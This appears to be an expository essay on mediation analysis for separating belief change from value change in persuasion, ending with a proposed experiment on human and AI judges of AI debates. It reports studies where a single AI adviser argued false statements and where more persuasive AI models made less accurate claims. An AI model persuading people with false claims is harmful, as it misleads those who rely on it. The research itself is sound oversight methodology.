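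Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, expected both routes to matter. Danish students read one of two newspaper articles about a government bill to reduce welfare benefits after six months. One had the headline "More people to be forced into jobs" and the other "New bill creates more poverty". Both gave the same basic facts and mentioned the other side's argument. A control group read about terrorism. The students then rated their support for the bill, the importance of five considerations, and various explanations of why people receive welfare. These are some of the averages, on scales from 0 to 1:

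| | Job article | Poverty article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the bill | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Importance of an incentive to work | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Importance of nobody being poor | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Importance of limiting the cost | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Belief that recipients are to blame | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Belief that outside causes are to blame | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.02 |

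The control group's average support was 0.44, so both articles had an effect. When Slothuus added the importance and belief ratings to the regression, the difference in support between the two articles fell from 0.19 to 0.11. Together, the mediators account for about two-fifths of the effect (0.08), and both kinds of rating contributed.

The route seemed to depend on how much the students knew about politics. Among the 88 most knowledgeable, the effect was 0.16 and only importance mediated it. Among the 69 in the middle, it was 0.31 and both routes mediated it. Among the 49 who knew least, it was 0.11 and not statistically significant. Slothuus had predicted this pattern, reasoning that well-informed people resist new claims and poorly informed people tend to miss them. But the groups were small, and by a rough calculation the 0.15 difference between the middle group and the most knowledgeable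 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.35.

The belief questions were also an odd choice for this bill, because they asked why people receive welfare, not what the cuts would do. If a student came to expect that the cuts would push people into work, that was a change in factual belief, but no question measured that belief, so its effect could be part of the remaining 0.11. One of the explanations for receiving welfare that the questions covered, that recipients "lack proper moral standards", is also at least partly a condemnation rather than a factual claim.

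In *News framing and public opinion* (2012), Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese report a much larger experiment, with 1,537 people. They too found that framing worked through both routes, but belief content was more prominent. Both routes were stronger among knowledgeable people, whereas Slothuus had found no content route among the most knowledgeable.

These studies may disagree partly because they used different messages. Slothuus points out that a single news story can tell one reader something new and remind another of something familiar. The definition of framing also matters. Nelson and Willey wrote in 2001 that the term is best reserved for messages that supply no new information, and researchers who choose their messages that way should expect few changes in belief. The quality of the questions could also affect the results. Slothuus averaged four or five answers to measure each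 belief but used a single question for each consideration's importance, and researchers usually underestimate a mediator's role when they measure it badly.

### Randomizing the article does not randomize the belief

All these estimates depend on an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. First, people who read different articles must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, among people who read the same article and have the same measured background, the belief each person ends up with must be as good as random. This second part fails if anything the researchers did not account for affects both the belief and the attitude. Imai's (2016) lecture *Causal Mechanisms* shows that even randomized experiments need this assumption.

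In the street example, party loyalty would violate the assumption. Suppose the mayor's party proposed the closure, and half the judges support that party. Each extra point of belief causes a 0.3-point rise in support for the closure. Loyalty to the party directly adds 2 points of support and also makes people more optimistic about the air.

| | Belief in cleaner air | Support for the closure |
|---|---|---|
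| Mayor's opponents, no article | 2 | 3.0 |
| Mayor's supporters, no article | 6 | 6.2 |
| Mayor's opponents, article | 4 | 5.0 |
| Mayor's supporters, article | 8 | 8.2 |

Among people who read the same thing, the mayor's supporters are 4 points higher on belief and 3.2 points higher on support. A regression that leaves out party therefore gives b = 3.2/4 = 0.8 instead of 0.3. The indirect effect is then estimated as 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 instead of 0.6, so the researchers conclude that the belief explains 80% of the article's effect when it explains 30%. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

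If the belief had no effect on support, the supporters would still score 2 points higher on support because of their loyalty. The regression would give b = 2/4 = 0.5, and the researchers would wrongly attribute half of the article's 2-point effect to the belief.

Researchers can account for party by asking about it beforehand and adding it to the regression, as long as beliefs also differ within each party. But many other things may affect both belief and support, such as owning a car or trusting experts. Measuring belief and support before the article as well, and analyzing the changes, removes the effect of differences that stay constant, but it doesn't help if loyal readers are quicker to accept both the article's evidence and its conclusion.

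Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists further ways to find mediation that isn't there. The measured mediator may be correlated with unmeasured ones, in which case the analysis attributes their effects to it. The attitude may also have changed the mediator, as when Rosenberg's hypnotized participants changed their beliefs to suit their new feelings.

### How a noisy belief question can look like a change in values

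Suppose instead there is no party loyalty and the article works entirely by changing the belief. It raises the belief by 2 points, and each of those points raises support by 1 point, so the true indirect effect is 2 and the true direct effect is zero.

Now suppose the belief question has a reliability of 0.5. This means that among people who read the same thing, half of the variance in the answers comes from real differences in belief and half is noise, such as careless clicking. The noise averages out when researchers compare the two groups, so they still find that the article raised the belief by 2. But it shrinks b, because many people who give a higher answer don't really hold a stronger belief:

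estimated b = reliability × true b = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The indirect effect is now 2 × 0.5 = 1, which leaves a direct effect of 1. A researcher who reads the direct effect as a change in values will conclude that values explain half of the article's effect, although nobody's values changed.

The error from noise can also offset the error from loyalty. In the party example, a belief question with a reliability of 0.5 would bring the inflated estimate of 0.8 down to 0.4, close to the true 0.3. Adding party to the regression would then remove the error from loyalty but worsen the error from noise, because people in the same party hold more similar beliefs and a larger share of the remaining differences in their answers is noise.

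Researchers can reduce the noise by asking two or three questions about each important belief. They can also estimate reliability by asking the control group the same question twice, then divide b by that estimate. This overcorrects if some people really changed their minds between the two measurements. Researchers shouldn't treat the direct effect as a measure of values. They should ask about values too, though those answers will also be noisy.

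### When one mediator changes the other

With two mediators, researchers usually put both into the second regression and calculate an indirect effect for each. This works if neither mediator affects the other. But beliefs and values often affect each other, as the experiments with essays on capital punishment suggest.

Suppose a speech contains no facts but raises how much listeners value cleaner air by 2 points. Each added point of value raises support by 0.5 directly and also raises belief that the air will improve by 1 point. Each added point of belief raises support by 0.3. The speech therefore raises support by 2 × 0.5 = 1 through value alone and by 2 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.6 through value and then belief, for a total of 1.6.

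| What the researchers do | Belief's share | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Measure only the belief | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Measure both | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Stop the value from changing | 0 | 0 |

The first row assumes that half of the differences in belief come from differences in value. Like party loyalty in the earlier example, value then raises both belief and support, which inflates b from 0.3 to 0.55. As a result, a speech that contains no facts appears to have worked mostly by informing people.

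Measuring both the belief and the value solves that problem but leaves another. The regression gives the value an indirect effect of 1.0 and attributes the other 0.6 to the belief, although the speech would have had no effect if the value had stayed the same. If the belief had instead changed first and then raised the value, the same regression would understate the belief's importance. A regression can't show which changed first if people gave all their answers at the same time.

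Including value in the analysis does not satisfy sequential ignorability either, because the assumption rules out any variable that the message changes and that affects both the mediator and the attitude. The framing studies have the same problem, since thinking that work incentives are important could make people more willing to blame welfare recipients, or blaming recipients could make people think work incentives are more important. Statisticians who reanalyzed framing experiments using data from Slothuus and others found that the original conclusions depended heavily on the assumption that the routes were independent.

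### Do critics of the method have a better test?

Green, Ha and Bullock (2010) argue in *Enough Already about "Black Box" Experiments* that the usual statistical methods for studying mediation are flawed, and that even sophisticated experiments need strong assumptions. They think studying mediation requires an extensive program of experiments. As a more modest start, they suggest measuring many outcomes and seeing which ones the message changes. If the message didn't change a belief, researchers may begin to argue that the belief doesn't explain why the message worked.

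This check, which Blackwell and colleagues call an intermediate outcome test, avoids the second regression. Roughly 40% of the articles in their review that tested explanations used it. But they prove that, in a randomized experiment without further assumptions, the test cannot establish or rule out that an effect passed through the mediator.

*Topics III*, a set of teaching materials on causal inference, shows why with a simulated example that could be adapted to the street as follows. Half the judges trust the newspaper and want cleaner air, so they support the closure when the article leads them to expect cleaner air. The other half are tenants who distrust the newspaper and fear that cleaner air will raise their rents. The article makes them doubt that the air will improve, so they support the closure too. The whole effect passes through the belief, but the average belief doesn't change.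 The usual regression also fails, because it gives the belief a coefficient of exactly zero.

People on opposite sides sometimes react in opposite ways, as in the example of the tenants. When Barron and colleagues asked moral questions first, the factual beliefs of the left and the right moved apart, but the overall average hardly changed.

Blackwell and colleagues also calculate how much an experiment can show about the indirect effect when the belief and the verdict are both yes-or-no answers. Here is an invented example, in percentages of each group:

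| | Expects cleaner air, supports | Expects it, opposes | Doesn't expect it, supports | Doesn't expect it, opposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Article | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The article raises both expectation and support from 40% to 60%, which looks like persuasion by changing a belief. But the formulas for bounding the indirect effect allow any value from −40 to +60 percentage points. More participants wouldn't narrow this range, because the calculation already treats the percentages as exact.

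The range shrinks to between −10 and +20 points if the article didn't make anyone stop expecting cleaner air. Blackwell and colleagues call this assumption monotonicity. Under monotonicity, the indirect effect can't be larger than the average change in the belief, so a belief that doesn't change on average can't explain any of the effect. Green and colleagues' suggestion then works for ruling out explanations, but it still can't establish one, since the range includes zero. Monotonicity may be reasonable for an article that argues for one side, but it is much less plausible for a debate, where one speaker says the air will improve, the other says it won't, and different judges believe different speakers.

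Monotonicity also allows a test, proposed by Kwon and Roth in 2024, of whether a belief explains the entire effect. Suppose the article raised the share of people who support the closure without expecting cleaner air from 10% to 18%. Under monotonicity, none of the 18% would have expected cleaner air without the article. The article therefore didn't change their belief, and if only that belief mattered, all of them would have supported the closure anyway. But only 10% of the control group support the closure without expecting cleaner air, so at least 8% of people must have come to support it for some other reason. For a researcher who suspects a change in values, this test is more useful than an estimate of a direct effect, although careless answers to the belief question could produce the same pattern.

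### Sensitivity analysis

The defenders of mediation analysis largely agree with the critics about the assumption. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search*, which explains the modern approach for policy evaluators, acknowledges that the commonly used methods rely on untestable assumptions and are often inappropriate even when those assumptions hold. The defenders respond by stating the assumption openly and using sensitivity analysis to calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion.

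Take the party example again, and suppose the researchers didn't ask about party. They have estimated b at 0.8 but worry about loyalty. They can consider the worst case, in which loyalty explains all the differences in belief among people who read the same thing, and try different guesses about how much it adds to support:

| Points that loyalty adds to support | Corrected b | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
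|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 (the truth) | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The indirect effect disappears only if loyalty adds 3.2 points, but it falls by almost a third if loyalty adds one point. The researchers can't tell from their data which row is right. They can compare the guesses with what other studies have found about parties and street closures, and readers who disagree can choose another row.

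Imai's version works on the same principle, but researchers assume a value for the correlation between the errors in the two regressions instead of guessing about a particular cause. That correlation sums up everything unmeasured that affects both belief and attitude. Researchers then report how large it would have to be for the indirect effect to be zero. The standard form covers causes that existed before the message, such as loyalty, but not a value that the message itself changed.

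Among the critics, Green and colleagues admit that their own suggestion assumes that a message affects everyone similarly, and Blackwell and colleagues say that every approach to causal mechanisms requires strong assumptions. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether an estimate with a sensitivity analysis is worth having. For separating beliefs from values, it is useful mainly when every plausible row of that analysis leads to the same conclusion. In the table above, the conclusion changes, because the belief explains most of the effect in the first two rows and less than a third of it in the others.

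### Assigning the belief as well as the message

If the problem is that nobody assigned the beliefs, researchers can try to assign them, for example by showing a random half of the judges a forecast of cleaner air. If the forecast raises the average belief by 1.5 points and average support by 0.45, then each point of belief raises support by 0.45/1.5 = 0.3, the right answer in the party example. Loyalty no longer distorts the estimate, because both groups contain equally many of the mayor's supporters, and noise in the belief question averages out.

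This requires the forecast to affect support only through the belief about the air, which is hard to arrange because people infer other things from what they read. The 0.3 is also an estimate for the people whose beliefs the forecast changed. If the article changed the beliefs of different people, who care less about the air, multiplying its 2-point effect on belief by 0.3 would overstate the indirect effect.

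In the parallel design, which Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto studied in 2013, researchers randomly divide participants between two experiments. In one, they assign only the message and leave people's beliefs free to vary, which gives the message's total effect. In the other, they assign both the message and the belief, which gives the controlled direct effect, the effect the message still has when the belief can't change. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect, but only if the message's direct effect on each person is the same whatever that person believes.

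The expectancy-value formula predicts that this condition fails whenever a message changes a value. In an earlier section, a speech about the town's duty to its children raised a judge's likelihood of cleaner air from 0.4 to 0.7 and its value from 5 to 6, which moved her score from −1 to +1.2. Suppose the researchers instead tell all the judges what the chance of cleaner air is, and the judges accept it:

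| Stated chance | Score without the speech | Score with the speech | Effect of the speech | Fall from the original 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 70% | +0.5 | +1.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100% | +2 | +3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The speech has a larger effect when cleaner air is more likely, so how much its effect falls depends on the chance of cleaner air that the researchers state.

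Blackwell, Avidit Acharya and Maya Sen treat the eliminated effect, which is the fall in a message's effect when a belief is fixed, as worth reporting in itself. It combines the indirect effect with the interaction between message and belief, and the design can't separate the two. But researchers don't have to assume that the interaction is zero, or that people's natural beliefs are as good as random. Survey experiments suit this approach because a researcher can fix a belief by stating a fact. If the effect of the speech falls a lot when the chance of cleaner air is fixed, the belief was part of the reason the speech worked.

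As with conditional questions, the judges have to accept the stated fact. If they still believe the speaker instead, the speech's effect on their beliefs will look like an effect on their values. After stating the fact, researchers should therefore ask the judges how likely they think cleaner air is, and check that the speech no longer changes the answer.

Bullock and Green propose another approach, implicit-mediation analysis, in which researchers add or remove ingredients of the message instead of trying to set a belief. The two-by-two design with facts and value arguments is an example. This approach estimates how much each ingredient adds to the effect, but it doesn't test whether the ingredient changed only what it was meant to change.

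None of these designs can fix a value as easily as a belief. A researcher can tell the judge to assume a 40% chance of cleaner air, but telling her to give clean air a weight of exactly 5 would mean little to her. Even with the beliefs fixed, the speech's remaining effect can include changes in her weights, or in beliefs the researcher didn't think to fix.

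## Running the test on an AI debate

### What debate experiments have measured

Experiments on AI debate have measured what judges believe and decide, but not what they care about. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected decisions from 507 human judges on ten scientific and technological topics. Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them, and said how confident they were. Some judges then read a three-round debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the specific statements, and chose again.

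Among the 92 judges who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 judges questioned a single AI adviser, who had instructions to defend either the true or the false statement. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change, but their confidence rose by 16 points, compared with 10 for the debate group. The reported percentages also show who changed their answers:

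| | Started right and switched | Started wrong and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Single adviser | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

Judges with a single adviser gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones, while judges who read a debate rarely gave up right answers.

The size of the debate's benefit is less certain. No group answered the questions twice with nothing relevant in between, and the debate group started below the 48.5% average for all the human judges. If that low start was only bad luck in guessing, regression to the mean could account for up to 7 of the 16 points.

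Carro and colleagues also ran a transfer test for factual beliefs. After the debate, 89 judges answered a question about a different subtopic of the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4% (95% interval 49% to 67%), compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate, and was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because the two debate groups ended up almost equally accurate. But the interval for the difference between the groups is about 28 points wide, so the data fit complete transfer and no transfer about equally well.

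The test also had too few judges to detect the effect it was meant to measure. Before the debate, judges' specific answers matched their general belief only 67% of the time. Someone with the true general belief would therefore get a related question right about 67% of the time, and someone with the false one about 33%. If a debate corrected the general belief of 16 in every 100 judges, accuracy on related questions would rise by only 16 × (0.67 − 0.33), or about 5 percentage points. Detecting that reliably would take well over a thousand judges per group.

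In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Over several sessions, 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 skeptics judged factual claims about it. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). According to the abstract, the improvement was greatest for people with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2 points, but that figure compares debate with the single adviser, who made those people less accurate. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate relative to their own starting accuracy.

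None of these questions depends on values, except in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), where AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. The researchers measured beforehand which side each debater favored and found that debaters won more often when they argued for that side. The only judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective, and nobody measured its values before or after a debate.

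As of late 2026, no published debate experiment appears to have measured judges' values before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues (2026) write that existing experiments mostly use questions with known answers, and they name the 2025 experiment as the only exception. They leave subjective questions to a separate paper because a change of opinion on such a question does not necessarily mean better judgment.

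The closest evidence comes from ordinary conversations with AI. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, a 2026 study, had people judge whether an act was appropriate in each of 20 moral dilemmas. They judged each dilemma alone, then after discussing it with one of two differently programmed AI models, and alone again later. These judgments can change with the facts a person imagines, even if the person's values stay the same.

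Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values directly. In each of three rounds, 200 Americans wrote advice about a different real dilemma and then completed a form of Schwartz's values questionnaire. In the second round, some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed AI-written text. The conversations moved reported priorities towards personal interests by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, although the AI had instructions not to recommend anything. The difference had almost disappeared by the third round.

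A general questionnaire can therefore detect a short-lived change, at least when many narrower values change together. But participants had just written advice that reused words and ideas from their conversations, so their answers may partly reflect what they had just been thinking about. A debate experiment needs a follow-up for the same reason.

It also needs more than the judges' impressions of the debaters. In that experiment, participants' opinions of the AI did not predict whose priorities shifted. In the Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.

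### A protocol for a value-laden question

Whether to close a main street has no correct answer, but many of the factual questions behind it do. Researchers could take ten real past closures, withhold the towns' names, and ask each judge to decide one case as if the closure had not happened yet. The towns' records would then show whether the air became cleaner and whether the shops lost trade. The ten should include successes and failures, so that favoring closures doesn't automatically make a judge more accurate.

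Before recruiting anyone, the researchers register two lists. The first contains factual statements that they draw from a pilot group and some practice debates, with exact thresholds and dates. The second contains the outcomes that judges will rate, the trade-offs they will make, and a verdict question that stipulates the facts. The researchers also register which comparisons matter most and what result would count against each explanation.

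Researchers then randomly assign judges to four arms:

| Arm | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Full debate | Two AI debaters argue about the closure however they like |
| Facts only | The debaters argue only about what the closure would do |
| Values only | The debaters take the fact sheet as given and argue about what the town should care about |
| No debate | The debaters argue about something unrelated, at the same length |

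Everyone gets the same fact sheet about their town. Reviewers who don't know the purpose of the experiment check the facts-only and values-only debates for arguments of the wrong kind. Both debaters should write each round at the same time, because Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that taking turns gave the second speaker an advantage.

The two sides of a debate can move different judges in opposite directions, so the average stays the same and the debate seems to have had no effect. One solution is to let a randomly chosen side write twice as much in each round, then compare judges who read more from supporters of the closure with judges who read more from its opponents. These judges all read unbalanced debates, so a few hundred others should read balanced ones if the budget allows.

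Each judge goes through these steps:

1. **A week before the debate**, the judge passes an attention check, reads the fact sheet, gives a first verdict, and answers the belief and value questions. A random half answer the belief questions first.
2. **On the day**, the judge reads the debate and gives a verdict on the closure.
3. **Straight afterwards**, the judge answers the belief and value questions again, in the same order as before.
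4. **Next come the transfer questions**, about the wood-stove ban and the town-hall cleaning, and an open question about what mattered most.
5. **Two weeks later**, the judge repeats the verdict and both sets of questions, and then learns what happened in the real town.

An additional group in the full-debate and no-debate arms gives only verdicts, to show whether the questionnaires affect the decision.

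*Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on supervising AI systems, describes the ideal judge as someone with neutral prior beliefs who does not know which answer the untrusted AI favors. Researchers can hide which answer the AI favors, but they won't find judges with neutral values, so they have to record each judge's values at the start.

The attention check comes first because a check after the debate can remove more people from a duller arm, and the arms are then no longer comparable. In 2026, Carro and colleagues used a check that followed the debate. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507, after removing those who failed the check, those who finished very quickly, and some at random to balance the groups.

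### How many judges

Suppose there are four main tests: whether the full debate changes beliefs, whether it changes values, and whether the facts-only and values-only arms change what they are supposed to. Dividing the usual 5% significance level by four raises the number of people needed per group from 15.7/d² to about 22.3/d², where d is the effect in standard deviations. If answers a week apart correlate at 0.66, as the moral ratings did in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, adjusting for the first answers multiplies this by 1 − 0.66², or 0.56. To detect a difference of 0.35 standard deviations between judges who heard more from one side and judges who heard more from the other, researchers need

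22.3 × 0.56 / 0.35² ≈ 102 people

on each side, or 204 per arm. Allowing for 15% to drop out, that is 240 per arm and 960 in all. The verdict-only groups add 240 each in two arms, for a total of 1,440. If each judge spends 40 minutes on the study at £12 an hour, payments come to about £11,500.

Some of the planned checks are weaker than the main tests. If the two question orders give different results and researchers use only the answers to whichever questions came first, they lose half the sample and can detect only differences of about 0.5. If only half of a change carries over to the wood-stove question, detecting it takes four times as many people. The transfer questions can therefore support an interpretation, but they will rarely be conclusive.

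The calculation also assumes that each judge reads a different debate. If ten judges share each transcript and their answers correlate at 0.05 as a result, the sample has to be 45% larger. AI debates are cheap to produce, so it makes sense to generate a new one for every judge.

### Scoring the changed beliefs

To find out whether judges became better informed, researchers need to compare each belief with the record. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared error penalized by the quadratic payment rule described earlier. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

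In the COVID-19 study, Rahman and colleagues report a final Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser. Debate did much better, but the judges' confidence was still of little use. The debate group was right 70% of the time, so it would have scored 0.21 by claiming 70% confidence in every answer. The adviser group would have scored better by claiming 50% every time.

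Rahman and colleagues also measured how far judges' confidence moved towards the truth. This measure can reward overconfidence. Suppose a judge considers many statements, 80% of them true, and a debater persuades her to raise her probability for each from 0.8 to 1. Her confidence moves 20 points in the right direction for the true statements and 20 points in the wrong direction for the false ones, an average gain of 12 points. But her average Brier score worsens, rising from 0.16 to 0.20, because she is now certain of every statement, including the 20% that are false.

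A persuasive AI may also win by making false claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* checked 466,769 claims that 19 AI models made to participants about 707 political issues. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In a debate, an opponent can point out the errors, but researchers should test whether this is enough to stop an AI from winning with false claims.

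Researchers can plant a false claim in a random half of the debates, for example that a similar closure doubled the shops' sales, and ask every judge about it afterwards. If the judges who read the claim believe it more than the other judges do, the opponent's replies did not fully correct it. Removing those replies from some of the debates would show how much they helped. Because the judges don't know the town's name, a false claim about it does little harm before the debriefing.

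Some facts, such as what sales would have been without the closure, can't be checked against a record. Researchers should still ask about them because they affect the verdict, but should report changes in the answers as changes in belief rather than gains or losses in accuracy.

### Four ways to reach the same verdict

Suppose that in one of the towns, the air became cleaner and the shops lost trade. The judges start with a score of −1, like the judge in the first section. After a debate in which the closure's supporters wrote twice as much as its opponents, the judges' average verdict is +1, while the no-debate group stays at −1. The table shows four invented sets of answers that could produce this change. The value of lost trade is −5 in all four, and the Brier score is the average for the two factual statements.

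| | Chance of cleaner air | Chance of lost trade | Value of cleaner air | Score from these answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5 | −1 | 0.26 |
| Beliefs moved towards the truth | 0.8 | 0.6 | 5 | +1 | 0.10 |
| Beliefs moved away from it | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | +1 | 0.50 |
| Values moved | 0.4 | 0.6 | 10 | +1 | 0.26 |
| Only the verdict moved | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5 | −1 | 0.26 |

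**Beliefs moved towards the truth.** The researchers can say that judges became better informed about the air and that their new belief is enough to account for the verdict. But the judges may have decided to support the closure for another reason and then adjusted their beliefs about the air to match, as people did after the capital punishment essays. In this town, the optimistic belief happened to be correct. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers can look at towns where the air did not improve, and at facts that count against the winning side. Judges who followed the evidence should accept those facts too.

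**Beliefs moved away from the truth.** Here the debate left judges worse informed about lost trade, and a town that relied on their verdict would be acting on a mistake. But 0.2 may still have been a sensible estimate if most closures like this one had left trade unharmed, in which case the town was unlucky. To tell bad luck from bad judgment, researchers can ask economists to make the same forecast from the evidence available at the time. They can also check whether judges' Brier scores got worse across all ten towns, since bad luck should not affect most of them.

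The result suggests **changed values** if the debate changed judges' rating of how good cleaner air is, by enough to change the verdict, while their listed beliefs stayed the same. The main alternative explanation is that the debate changed an unlisted belief, such as whether exhaust fumes cause asthma. If the rating also rises in the facts-only arm, the judges probably learned something. A more direct check is to ask judges how good cleaner air would be if it had no effect on health. A lasting change in values should also raise support for the wood-stove ban, provided that judges' beliefs about stoves haven't changed.

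If only the verdict moved, researchers can conclude that the listed beliefs and values don't explain the change, but not that the weights changed. The judges may have learned that closing the street would prevent road injuries, an effect nobody asked them about. In that case, they may mention it in their answers to the open question, and their verdict with the facts stipulated shouldn't change if the question convincingly rules out other effects. If that verdict also moves, a change in weights becomes more plausible. If the ordinary verdict returns to −1 after two weeks, the judges may only have been going along with whoever wrote more.

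Real results will usually combine changed beliefs and changed values. If the likelihood of cleaner air rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and its value from 5 to 7, the score is 4.2 − 3 = +1.2, although neither change alone would have made it positive. The researchers should then report both changes and the verdict each would have produced alone.

### AI judges

Using AI models as judges would make the experiment much cheaper, but they don't reliably match human judges. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges not told to do so. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%,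 a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

Most of these AI judges could answer many of the questions before the debate, so they had less to learn from it than the human judges did. Carro and colleagues therefore told some of them to hold a false general belief, but also to revise it if the debate gave them good reasons. They acknowledge that a model that then changes its answer may be following the instruction to revise rather than changing a belief. Using unnamed towns would reduce the problem, as long as the model can't identify the town.

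AI judges have a large advantage over human ones because researchers can give the same transcript to separate copies of a model and ask each copy a single question. One copy estimates the likelihood of cleaner air and another rates its value, so neither answer can influence the other. Because the copies start out identical, researchers can multiply one copy's likelihood by another's value, which would be a mistake with two different people. However, a speech about the town's children could still raise both the likelihood and the value, because both copies read it.

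Separate copies also make it practical to ask for a verdict under every combination of facts. A person would tire of the questions or try to be consistent with earlier answers. With two consequences, there are four combinations: only cleaner air, only lost trade, both, or neither. If the score for "cleaner air and no lost trade" is 5 without the transcript and 10 with it, the debate has changed how much cleaner air counts in the model's decision.

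A model's stated values may not be stable enough to measure. *The Staircase of Ethics*, a 2025 paper, presented AI models with dilemmas in five steps and found that their ranking of moral values changed between the first step and the last. In their 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions and kept only the 145 on which none of their four debater models changed its position when the question was reworded.

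Researchers should ask each value question in about ten different wordings before the debate. If a model's rating of cleaner air ranges from 3 to 8 depending on the wording, a rise from 5 to 6 on one wording after the debate is little evidence that its values changed. Researchers should also check that the ratings predict the model's verdicts when the facts are stipulated. If a model rates clean air at 10 but ignores it when deciding, the rating is little evidence of its values.

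Running a thousand copies of one model gives a precise measurement of that model, but for generalizing to other judges, the copies are closer to one judge than to a thousand. Models can differ widely. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of AI models debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from Reddit. When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became one of the most likely to conform. An experiment that used only one of these models in one format would have given a misleading picture of AI judges in general.

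### Value words in a transcript

People can change which values they express in writing without changing the values they hold. Having AI models label the values expressed in thousands of comments would be even easier than using questionnaires, but it would not by itself show whether the writers' values had changed.

Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and reward commenters who change their minds. An AI model rated every comment on Schwartz's 19 values. Posters were less likely to report a change of mind when their expressed values differed more from the commenter's over the whole conversation, with the odds falling by about a third for each standard deviation of difference. The difference in the opening exchange did not significantly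 predict persuasion. They take this as a sign that successful commenters increasingly appeal to what the poster already cares about.

The causation could also run the other way. The measure for the whole conversation includes the poster's later comments, so the two may sound more alike because the poster was persuaded. Suppose a poster learns that a tax falls mostly on poor tenants and replies, "You're right, that isn't fair." The reply expresses fairness, but the poster may have cared about fairness all along and only been wrong about the tax. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh describe their ratings as approximations of people's priorities, not direct observations, and recommend asking participants about their values too.

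Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, compared AI-generated debates with human ones on 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions. The AI debates appealed to between 5.4 and 5.6 of Schwartz's ten basic values on average, and the human debates to 4.9. Individual AI speeches also spread their appeals over more values than human ones did. Li and colleagues say they measured appeals in the text, not anyone's moral commitments.

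Their method describes the message a judge receives, but the judge may not respond to it. A debater can mention safety in every speech without making the judge care more about it. Another might change how much the judge cares about clean air by telling a story about one child's asthma that never names a value.

A judge's written explanation at least comes from the right person, but it is written to justify the verdict, so its value words will tend to change whenever the verdict does. A judge who opposed the closure would write about the shopkeepers' livelihoods. If an air-quality study then changed her mind, she would write about health, even if she valued both as much as before. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that AI models' explanations shared more values when the models agreed on a verdict, as one would expect whether or not any model's values had changed.

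The labels are also noisy. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had an AI model label each explanation with up to five values. A person then labeled a sample of the same explanations, and the two sets of labels had an average overlap of 0.53, where 1 means identical. The model's own labels from two runs had an overlap of only 0.64. If the labels for a judge's explanations before and after a debate differ by one or two values, labeling noise alone could be the cause.

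Transcripts are more useful for checking the experiment itself. Researchers can search the values-only debates for factual claims that should not be there, and the full debates for consequences missing from the belief questionnaire. If ambulance delays come up in a third of the practice debates, the researchers can add a question about them before the first judge takes part.
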